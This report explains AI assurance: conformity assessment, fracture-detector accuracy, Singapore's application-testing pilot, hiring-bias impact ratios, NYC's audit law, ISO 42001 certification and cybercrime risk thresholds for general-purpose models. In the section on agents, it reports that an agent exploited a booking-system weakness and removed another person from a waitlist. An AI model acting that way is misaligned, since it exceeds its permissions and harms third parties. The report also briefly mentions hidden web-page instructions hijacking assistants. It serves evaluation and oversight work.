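# AI assurance: what its tools can do for general-purpose AI, how large the market may become, and what policy would change

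## What AI assurance is, who provides it and what "mature" means

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, so that people who did not build it can decide whether to rely on it. This definition follows the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs. Evaluating means judging its risks, usually against a benchmark. Communicating means putting the result in a form others can use, such as a report or, in time, a certificate. The term "assurance" began in accounting and spread to cyber security and quality management before anyone applied it to AI.

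AI assurance is a young field that covers very different kinds of work. Its providers include consultants who draft a hospital's AI policy and teams of specialists who test whether they can get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack.

### A hospital and a fracture detector

Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that detects broken bones on CT scans. The developer claims that the software catches 94 of every 100 fractures. Its evidence is a test in which it ran the software on scans that radiologists had already diagnosed and counted the fractures the software found. The developer is the assessor here, and the hospital relies on the result, as do the doctor who decides whether to send a patient home and the patient.

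The hospital is hypothetical, but the figure is based on *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the results of 44 studies. Average sensitivity (the share of real fractures that the software flags) was 0.94 when the test scans came from the study group or from the hospital that had developed the algorithm, and 0.85 when they came from elsewhere. For individual commercial products it ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. At these rates, the software misses 6, 15, and 20 to 32 of every 100 fractures, respectively. The groups include different studies of different products, and the researchers did not compare them statistically, so the gap does not measure a decline in any one product's performance. It is still a good reason to ask a vendor where the test scans came from.

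Sensitivity also leaves out false alarms. On scans from elsewhere, pooled specificity (the share of cases without a fracture that the software correctly leaves alone) was 0.92. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a fracture, software with those rates would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag 72, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. Overall accuracy can hide even more. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, two commercial X-ray tools had high accuracy for every abnormality because most of the cases were negative, but their sensitivity varied widely between abnormalities.

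In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise hospitals to ask a vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The request for a local sample is probably the most valuable, because it lets the hospital see how the tool performs on patients like its own instead of inferring this from results on other patients.

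*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies assessments by who carries them out. The developer's own test is a first-party assessment. If the hospital runs the software on its old scans, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessor is independent of the developer and has no such interest. An outside consultant's work is still first-party if the consultant acts for the developer and under its control, so a buyer who reads "externally reviewed" in a brochure should find out who controlled the reviewer.

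### Applications and general-purpose models

The fracture detector is an application, a product with a stated use in a known setting. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. The UK government's guidance illustrates the difference with GPT-4, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system people use to access it.

Suppose the same hospital now buys a tool that drafts discharge letters using a large language model, a type of general-purpose model that produces text. Assessors have to examine both the tool and the model. The tool has a limited job, so doctors can check a sample of its letters for mistakes. People may also be using the model to write software and tutor schoolchildren, and nobody can list everything they will try. Its assessors therefore have to ask much more open questions, such as whether it would give real help to somebody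 planning an attack.

Neither assessment replaces the other. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit of a company building on one of the most capable models is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. They also want separate assessments of high-risk uses. Even if the language model passed its audit, the hospital would still need to check whether its discharge letters give the right dose.

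### From a test to a certificate

Buyers and sellers of assurance use five words loosely, and the differences affect what a result is worth.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as running the fracture detector on 2,000 scans. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for harmful or faulty behaviour by people or programs acting as adversaries. It resembles the older practice of penetration testing, in which a company pays skilled attackers to break into its network. Red-teaming also shares a limitation that Brundage and colleagues point out in penetration testing: an easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt does not show that they would hold against a better attacker.

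An audit compares a system or an organisation with requirements, and under the ISO/IEC definition the auditor needs those requirements before starting. Without them there may be a useful review, but there is nothing to audit against. Certification comes afterwards. It is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or person meets the requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, the ISO/IEC term is "declaration". Accreditation sits one level up and attests that the certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. (Hospitals use the word differently. An "accredited" hospital is one that has itself passed an inspection.)

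*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, puts these steps in order. Someone specifies requirements, an assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and someone decides whether the evidence is good enough. A certificate can follow only after that decision, and later checks keep it valid. A weakness in any step makes the result unreliable. In their example, a buyer wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe. A certificate against a standard that covers only the cord doesn't show this, because the standard leaves out the heating element.

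A buyer could already make that mistake in medical AI. The Joint Commission offers a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the programme recognises hospitals and health systems. The guidance behind it expressly does not validate the tools, so a hospital could be certified for its good procedures and still have a poor fracture detector.

### What is on sale, and who supplies it

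*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey of the British market by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found two main groups of products. The first consists of consulting, training and procedural services and tools, which help an organisation plan its assurance and set up the right processes. The second consists of technical tools for assessing AI systems. An adviser from the first group would help the hospital decide who may approve a new AI tool and who hears about it when one goes wrong. The hospital could spend a lot on such advice without learning how often its software is wrong. A product from the second group would run the fracture detector on local scans and report the misses.

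A purchase in either group does not guarantee much yet. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the quality of the goods and services on the market "currently unclear". It cites a World Privacy Forum review suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves lead to harm.

Six kinds of organisation do the work, and they get their money in different ways.

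| Supplier | Where the money comes from | In DSIT's market figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist assurance firms | Clients' fees | Yes |
| Diversified consultancies and professional-services firms | Clients' fees, with assurance as one service among many | Yes |
| AI developers | Sales of AI products and of assurance tools and services | Yes |
| In-house teams at companies that adopt AI | Mostly the employer's own budget | Yes |
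| Non-profit evaluators and research bodies | Philanthropy, grants and some payments from AI companies | No |
| Government institutes | Public budgets | No sales to count |

AI developers are the largest group of suppliers in the British survey. DSIT suggests this is because developers can see how they built a model and what went wrong in testing, while outsiders often cannot. An in-house team that works only for its own employer makes no sales, so a market total that includes such teams covers more than what buyers pay to outside assessors.

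DSIT left out non-profit, academic and research organisations on the ground that they do not provide commercial services, but Brundage and colleagues describe AI assessment organisations as funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess. The omission matters a good deal for general-purpose models, because non-profits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do much of the specialised testing of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues put the dedicated safety-evaluation workforce across non-profits and government-backed institutes at probably a few hundred full-time staff. Revenue from AI assurance could double through sales of policy advice and compliance software without adding anyone to that workforce.

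### Five questions for judging maturity

People who call AI assurance "immature" may mean that the firms are small, that standards are missing, or that the tests do not work. Five questions are more useful to someone who has to rely on an assessment.

1. Does the test predict what happens in real use?
2. Would two competent assessors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence?
3. Does anyone know how often the assessment is wrong?
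4. Is there an agreed level of acceptable risk?
5. Does the assessor have enough access to the system, and enough independence from its maker?

Even for the fracture detector, it is hard to predict performance in use from test results. Testing the software on another hospital's scans helps, but it doesn't show how accurate diagnoses will be when a doctor uses it. In the pooled studies, the software alone did slightly better than unaided human readers, yet readers who had its help improved little further. Husarek and colleagues therefore call for prospective trials of the effect on patients. The gap between testing and use is wider for general-purpose models. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, and assessors mostly look at single exchanges, whereas users may work with a model for weeks.

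Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which assessors agree. Even the diagnoses treated as correct in these radiology studies depend on it, because they often came from a radiologist's report or a consensus of several readers. Assessors of general-purpose models have less of a shared standard. Brundage and colleagues found that they used different scoring rules and different assumptions about who might cause harm and how, and often didn't publish their prompts. As a result, comparing two assessments can be meaningless.

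An assessment's error rate is different from the product's error rate. The fracture studies estimate the software's sensitivity, the share of breaks it detects, at 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.91). Estimating how often a favourable assessment turns out to be wrong requires a record of products that passed and then failed in use. Red-teaming rarely comes with such a record, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

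Measurement cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Husarek and colleagues label any sensitivity from 0.70 up to 0.90 "moderate" to make their results easier to read, but a hospital cannot use that label to judge whether missing 15 fractures in 100 is tolerable. The hospital has to decide, presumably by looking at what its radiologists miss now. Organisations differ over what counts as a dangerous capability in general-purpose models, and they often do not state the criteria for passing.

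Assessors with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of its developer. The developer itself has full access and the least independence. An outside assessor may get anything from access to the system's inner workings to just a folder of documents. At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators of the leading models could only send queries and read the replies, and they rarely had more than a few weeks to test. ISO/IEC distinguish independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). A non-profit that no AI company controls may still hesitate over a harsh finding about a company if it needs that company's goodwill to see the next model. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

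### Mature enough for which decision?

How good the answers need to be depends on how the result will be used. If a radiologist reads every scan and the software only offers a second look, the radiologist may still catch a fracture that the software misses. Decent results on outside data, a trial on local scans and regular checks might be enough. If the hospital wants the software to clear scans that no human will read, that evidence is not enough. The hospital would need to know the miss rate for each part of the body, since pooled sensitivity was 0.92 for ribs and only 0.82 for spines, and to set a limit on misses beforehand. The Joint Commission and CHAI take a similar approach to monitoring, with more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than for tools that help with paperwork.

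The spread is even wider for general-purpose models. A company choosing between two models to draft marketing copy can rely on a rough benchmark, because a bad choice does little harm and soon becomes obvious. A government that wants to conclude that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons needs much stronger evidence, because an error could be catastrophic and might go unnoticed until the harm was done. Brundage and colleagues therefore reject a single, all-purpose "audit" and propose graded assurance levels, which state how much confidence an audit can give.

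Some kinds of assurance can be more mature than others, even within one company. Conventional security auditing is well established, and some leading AI developers pay for it. It includes penetration tests and certification against ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Methods for assessing dangers specific to AI are far less developed. These dangers include theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and inputs crafted to defeat its safeguards. Passing a conventional security audit therefore gives buyers solid evidence about a developer's IT controls, but very little about how its model will behave.

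## Testing an AI application and the company that runs it

Commercial assurance firms mostly either test an AI product in the use its owner intends or check whether the company that runs it has sound procedures. Both produce a document that a sales team can show to customers, so buyers easily mistake one for the other. A product test is harder to do well, but buyers usually learn more from it about how the product will behave.

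### From a stated use to a result

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models (LLMs). Its three stages are choosing the risks and pass marks, running the tests, and analysing the results. Changi General Hospital in Singapore provides an example. Its tool summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up under established guidelines. In 2025 the hospital entered the tool in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA ran with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes what the testers did.

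They began with how each application is used and whom it affects. The hospital worried that the tool would pull the wrong facts from a report or recommend the wrong follow-up for a patient. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, worried about content that would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Checkmate, a fact-checking service, worried that scammers would trick its tool into calling a fraudulent message authentic. All three products could use the same language model, yet their lists of harms would barely overlap.

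Testers next choose what to measure, and familiar terms can mislead them because one term can have several definitions. A "faithfulness" score may count the statements in a summary that the source supports, or only check that nothing in the summary contradicts the source. If a report doesn't mention smoking and the summary calls the patient a non-smoker, that claim fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Averages can also mislead, because a quality score that weights every fact equally could rate a colonoscopy summary highly even if the summary gives the wrong number of polyps.

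The testers then need data. Changi General had historical records, but a medical specialist had to annotate them afresh before testers could use them in automated tests. Where records are missing, testers write realistic cases or generate them with another model. Public benchmarks are of limited help. IMDA lists none for bias in decisions, because the definitions of fairness and of an acceptable outcome depend on the use.

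The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators access the application as its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory, but in an isolated copy so that nothing leaks into live systems. At Changi General, the testing firm Softserve first compared the tool's final output with a specialist's reference answer. It then added two checks on the intermediate steps. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the specialist's list, and the other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what the recommendation should have been. If the final answer is wrong, these checks show whether the model misread the report or made a mistake afterwards.

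No pass mark suits every application. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests two ways to do so. The organisation can name failures it will not accept, however rare, then fix the application and retest it until they stop appearing. For everything else, it can compare the application with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job.

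The number of test cases limits what a pass can show. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred. If 300 representative cases produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because a tool with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure. Rarer failures take far more cases to detect. For a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases, a tester needs about 92,000 random prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives a figure of roughly 10,000 in a guest essay in the pilot report, but that many prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing the failure even once.

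A useful report breaks the results down by type of case and uses the logs to explain the failures. It should also state the product version and where the test data came from, since the result holds only for that combination. After release, the owner has to keep testing because the product's connections to other software and its users' habits change. Fixing one problem can also create another elsewhere, which sometimes happened when testers examined a voice chatbot that trains medical students in Singapore, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*.

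### A bias audit with numbers

One of the pilot's products, MIND Interview, screens and evaluates job candidates. Its tester measured bias with impact ratios, which take only simple arithmetic.

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women and selects 70 men and 60 women for interviews. The selection rates are 35% and 30%, so the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86. Since 1978, American regulators have used a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.86 is above that threshold.

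Now split the same 400 applicants by race as well as sex.

| Selected for interview | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 200 |
| Total | 70 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 130 of 400 |

The ratio by race is also 0.86, so the tool passes again. But it selects 20% of Black women, compared with 40% of both Black men and white women, a ratio of 0.50. An audit that looked at sex and race only separately would miss this disparity. The testers of MIND Interview calculated ratios for sex, race and the two combined.

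Even a full set of impact ratios doesn't show why selection rates differ or whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery would give a ratio close to 1.0 if enough people applied. The ratio is also unstable when numbers are small. If a tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, and picking one more woman would raise it to 1.0. A ratio of 80% or more is also not a safe harbour in American law. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a study for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, note that under the federal guidelines smaller differences can sometimes amount to adverse impact and larger ones sometimes do not. An impact ratio is best used to decide whether to look further.

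Kaye and Dixon's larger complaint is that programmers have written the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold into software and applied it far outside American hiring. They examined more than 30 governance tools and related documents, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. They then checked these for three measures that scholars had criticised: the four-fifths rule, including software packages that build on it, and SHAP and LIME, two techniques for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output. Seven of the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three, which is the source of the "38%" in the UK government's roadmap.

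Seven out of 18 is 38.9%, so Kaye and Dixon write "more than 38%", whereas the UK government writes "up to". The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because a mention was enough to count. The US Government Accountability Office's framework is among the seven because it names one fairness package, AI Fairness 360, as an example of guidance to consider. The OECD's whole catalogue counts as a single tool, although 15 of its entries feature the criticised measures. Kaye and Dixon did not measure harm, and a sample of public guidance can't show how many commercial products share the problem. It does show that an official source doesn't guarantee a suitable metric, since IMDA's own AI Verify software was one of the seven.

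### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year if they use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions. They must also publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

Few employers seem to publish audits or notify applicants as New York City's AI law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5% and 3%. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer that uses no tool covered by the law has nothing to publish, and SHRM's *New York City AI law* reports that employers have wide discretion in deciding whether the law covers them. Someone checking a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is exempt or ignoring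 the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department, too, struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed neither the tool nor an audit of it, according to the announcement as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the department found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) links partly to poor handling of complaints.

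Penalties are also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) puts them at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. A $500 fine gives a large employer little reason to publish an embarrassing ratio, though fines for repeat violations could add up. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may change. For now, New York's experience is better evidence of how hard it is to police hidden software than of whether bias audits work.

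### What Singapore's testers found hard

The Singapore pilot was voluntary. It brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application and 16 specialist testing firms, about half of them from Singapore and the rest from eight other places. Each application had to be live or on its way to release, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation. Besides the hospital's summariser and the hiring tool, the firms tested an airport chatbot, an anti-money-laundering assistant, a coding assistant and a generator of emails to wealthy bank clients. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal use, and in 12 cases a person stayed involved in the workflow.

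Most owners worried first about accuracy. Their next concerns were whether the application followed their industry's rules and whether it produced harmful content. A chatbot can also be too cautious, so the testers at Changi Airport measured how often the chatbot there refused requests it should have answered.

Knowing which tests to run and how to read the results was harder than running them. "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part," said Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris. The most common complaint was about test data, which 13 of the 17 teams struggled to find or generate. Five ran into confidentiality, privacy or security limits, and five had technical trouble connecting to the application. Four couldn't see enough of what happened between input and output. Four needed more time from subject experts, and the organisers think people generally underestimate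 those experts' workload.

Many of the pairs spent only 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, though a few spent hundreds. A buyer can use those figures as a rough guide to the price of a limited test, but probably not of a thorough one. The pairs spent so much of their time deciding what to test and how that they had little left for running the tests.

The pilot offers good evidence about how to test, but very weak evidence about whether the tests work. IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the results, so they can't say how many applications passed or whether those that passed did well afterwards. The owners decided which risks mattered, and the testers covered only some of them. The pilot also didn't check whether two firms would reach the same verdict on the same product. Participants' requests in the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* include standards that would lead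 two testers to the same outcome when they examine one system.

A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. An application's owner hires a tester on commercial terms, and the two publish a case study. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The newer applications include a hiring agent, a clinical guidance chatbot for junior doctors and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Singapore has also begun to accredit testing firms, starting with five in October 2026.

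### Certifying the company

A company can also pay for assurance of how it manages AI, without anyone testing its product. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs its use of AI. It is in the same family as ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard to which some AI developers are already certified.

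To earn a certificate, a company has to define the scope of its management system, set policies, identify and treat risks, operate controls, monitor how they perform and keep improving. An outside auditor checks that the system runs as documented and returns every year. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, acknowledges in *ISO 42001 AI management system* that the certificate is not evidence about any single product and that a certified organisation "can still ship a weak model". ISO (2025) also published a standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, under which they certify the management system.

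Suppose the firm that sells the screening tool is certified. Its procedures may require a yearly bias test and a committee to review the result. The auditor can confirm that the test took place, the committee met and staff carried out its decisions. If the committee saw the ratio of 0.50 for Black women and accepted it with written reasons, the firm may still have followed its procedures. An auditor might well question the decision, but the standard doesn't set an acceptable ratio.

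The certificate is still useful to a customer who will depend on the supplier for years, because a company that has named the people responsible for each tool and keeps a record of faults is more likely to notice a bad result and act on it. But the certificate doesn't establish legal compliance. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the EU's AI Act, for example, sets requirements for individual systems, while 42001 mainly concerns an organisation's practices.

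The British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, offers certification against 42001 and also sells a service that tests AI applications themselves. The client hands over its metrics, dataset and model, and BSI tests and verifies them and reports on data quality, performance, robustness and bias (Roberts, 2025, *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry*). If the claims hold up, the client gets a letter confirming its performance figures, according to BSI's *AI Algorithm Auditing & Dataset Testing*. A BSI representative told AI Magazine (2024) that assurance for traditional medical devices comes largely from how a company designs and manages them, but that AI depends so heavily on its training data that assessors also have to examine the data and the algorithm.

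For a hospital buying a fracture detector, BSI's letter would be much more informative than a 42001 certificate, because it concerns the product. But the client chooses the metrics and supplies the data. BSI could correctly confirm that the software has 94% sensitivity on scans from the developer's own hospital, and the software could still miss more fractures in another hospital's patients. The buyer should ask for the full report and find out whose patients are in the dataset. The letter also wouldn't cover errors that the client's metrics leave out.

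### What a stated use makes easier, and what it doesn't

These tests are feasible because each product has a stated purpose. The hospital can list the kinds of report that its summariser will read, find a doctor who knows the right answers, and compare the tool with the staff who do the work now. The follow-up guideline is a decision tree, so part of the output has a single correct answer that ordinary code can check. With the hiring tool, an auditor can count who gets through.

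Testing is less clear-cut when the product runs on a general-purpose model. A medical report has many acceptable summaries, and the model may write a different one each time it is given the same report. Human experts can judge them, but slowly, so most testers in the pilot used another language model as a judge. Such a judge's verdicts can vary between runs, and it may share the biases of the system it is marking. Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, sees a particular risk when the judge and the product use the same family of models, though PwC had not found this problem in its own assessments. Experts therefore have to mark a sample by hand to check the judge.

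The stated use also restricts the owner more than the users. An airport can build a chatbot to answer questions about flights, but passengers can type anything, and some will try to make it misbehave. The owner also usually can't inspect the underlying model. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, last year's test was of a different product, even if the screen looks the same.

Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add another problem because they can complete a task in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success. IMDA's guide to testing agents, which came out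 in October 2026, therefore covers which tools the agent used, what information it saw and whether it kept within its permissions, as well as the result. Testers find this out by reading logs, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute says is tough to do reliably, at scale and on a limited budget.

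## Assessing the risks of a general-purpose model, step by step

Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so its assessors start from a serious harm and work back to the tests. They describe how the model could contribute to the harm, find out how much of it happens already, and decide how much more would be too much. Then they test the model and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and write down the argument for releasing the model. Criminal use of a model in cyberattacks is a good example because much of the damage is financial and many people have tried to estimate it.

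### Describe the route to harm

"Cybercrime" is too broad to test. An assessor needs to know who the criminals are, what they do now, where they get stuck and what the model would change. Suppose a gang extorts money from companies. It gets into a company's network with a stolen password or through a software flaw, moves through the network, finds files the company can't do without, copies and locks them, and demands a ransom. A model might write the email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, find the software flaw, or sort the stolen files.

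An assessor can test each of these separately, but they don't matter equally. If the gang already has more passwords than it can use, better emails won't help it much. A model that did the slow work inside the network could let the same gang attack many more companies.

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), estimates the damage from each type of crime by multiplying three figures: the number of potential victims, the share of them that criminals hit in a year, and the average cost of an incident. It then adds up the results for all types of crime. AI could raise the share of victims by automating attacks, or raise the average cost by helping intruders pick out the most valuable data. It could also create new types of crime, such as hiding instructions on a web page to hijack somebody's AI assistant.

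They count fraud as well as hacking, partly because data stolen from companies often ends up with fraudsters. People who work on AI risk tend to concentrate on hacking, but an assessor who tested only for that would miss a large part of the harm.

### Set a baseline

A developer may decide to act if its model would raise cybercrime by 20%, but it then needs a baseline for the damage cybercrime already does. Existing estimates of the yearly damage worldwide run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 of them and found that some of the best known do not measure actual losses. Three models that the research institute RAND published in 2018 give totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what companies could lose if attacks succeeded, without accounting for how often attacks happen. The third takes the losses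 from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a database and applies them to whole industries.

Complaints to the FBI at least concern real losses, which came to $16.6 billion in 2024, but most victims never complain. If only a tenth of them do, and losses elsewhere are in proportion to GDP, worldwide losses are $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8, or about $631 billion. The estimate falls to about $70 billion if nine-tenths of victims complain.

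Surveys avoid this problem by asking a random sample of people or firms whether they have been victims. For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up the results of a British government survey of 2,180 firms.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | Survey |
| Share of those firms that suffered a harmful outcome | 16% | Survey |
| Average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 (about $10,600) | Survey |
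| Cost of all incidents compared with the worst one | × 3 | Judgement |
| British firms with employees | 1.4 million | Official statistics |
| Whole economy compared with the private sector | × 1.8 | Government share of GDP |
| World compared with Britain | × 32 | GDP |

The first three rows give about $730 per firm, and the whole calculation gives just under $180 billion, which Lukosiute and colleagues round to $200 billion. The fourth row is the weakest because firms that had been attacked reported about 20 attacks a year on average, but the survey recorded only the cost of the worst. The total would be about $60 billion if the worst attack were the only costly one, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally costly. Lukosiute and colleagues stay near the low end because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage, which seems reasonable but is a guess.

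For individuals, they started from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of cybercrime. They put worldwide losses at roughly $200 billion, but their working is inconsistent. Their table of inputs lists the six crimes as 14% of all cybercrime against individuals, but the formula printed with it divides by 30%, which gives $207 billion. Dividing by 14% would give about $444 billion.

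Their last component is spending on defence. Market researchers estimate worldwide cybersecurity spending at $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint and counted half of it, assuming the other half pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost the business figure already includes.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Using 14% for the individual losses would raise it to nearly $750 billion, which is still within the interval. The estimate is crude, since it could be wrong by a factor of five, but it is far more useful than the published figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

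### Choose a threshold

Developers use two kinds of threshold. A damage threshold is the amount of extra harm that would be too much. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model makes that much harm plausible. Reaching it triggers stronger safeguards or a delay.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a damage threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy used a similar level, but Anthropic later dropped the explicit figure. At least one AI company and SB 53, a California law on the most capable models, use $1 billion. How large an increase in crime each figure represents depends on the baseline.

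| Extra damage per year | If cybercrime now costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

On the central estimate, a 20% rise would add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think criminals could plausibly cause that increase by doing what they already do, but more efficiently. If the baseline were $100 billion, cybercrime would have to double to reach the same threshold. A developer that set the threshold without a baseline wouldn't know whether it would be crossed easily or almost never.

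The 20% applies to all cybercrime and all the spending on defence. If a model helped only with attacks on businesses, which account for about $200 billion, their cost would have to rise by 50% to add $100 billion.

Many thresholds also fit cybercrime poorly, because safety policies mostly concern single catastrophes. SB 53 likewise counts the damage from a single incident. WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, cost about $10 billion by a high estimate. Thousands of small gangs could together cause ten times that damage without any one attack coming near a $100 billion limit. A developer therefore has to decide whether its threshold covers one event or a year's total, and readers need to know which it is to compare two companies.

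A developer can't observe the damage before release and would struggle to measure it afterwards. The estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 20% rise would be too small to detect. This is the main reason for having capability thresholds as well. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases such a model.

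Turning that description into a sum of money still takes judgement. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of attacks, tracking signs that criminals are using AI in each, and having a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists estimate the combined effect. Whatever the method, the developer should fix the threshold before seeing the test results, because it will have more reason to move the threshold afterwards.

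### Test what the model can do

Testers usually begin with the safeguards switched off and give the model suitable tools and plenty of attempts, to find out what it could do for a criminal who got past the safeguards. Four methods are available, and most serious assessments combine them.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that a computer can mark. In cybersecurity these are often "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, so a developer can run them on every new version and save the expensive tests for models that do well. But a model that scores well on these exercises may not perform as well against real networks.

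In expert red-teaming, security professionals spend days or weeks working with the model on practice networks. They can try uses that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. They can also recognise a near miss, such as an attack that failed because of a mistyped command that any competent criminal would correct. Their results depend heavily on who they are and how long they have.

A controlled trial, unlike either of these methods, measures whether the model helps people, which is what matters if the criminal stays involved. The organisers give all participants the same task in an isolated network and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. The comparison group should have the tools criminals already have, such as a search engine and an older model.

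METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with this design, but on machine learning rather than crime. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

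Trials are expensive because they need many people. If 20% of novices can complete an attack without the model and 40% can with it, organisers need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting smaller effects takes far larger groups, and even an effect as small as a 2% rise in crime could matter a great deal.

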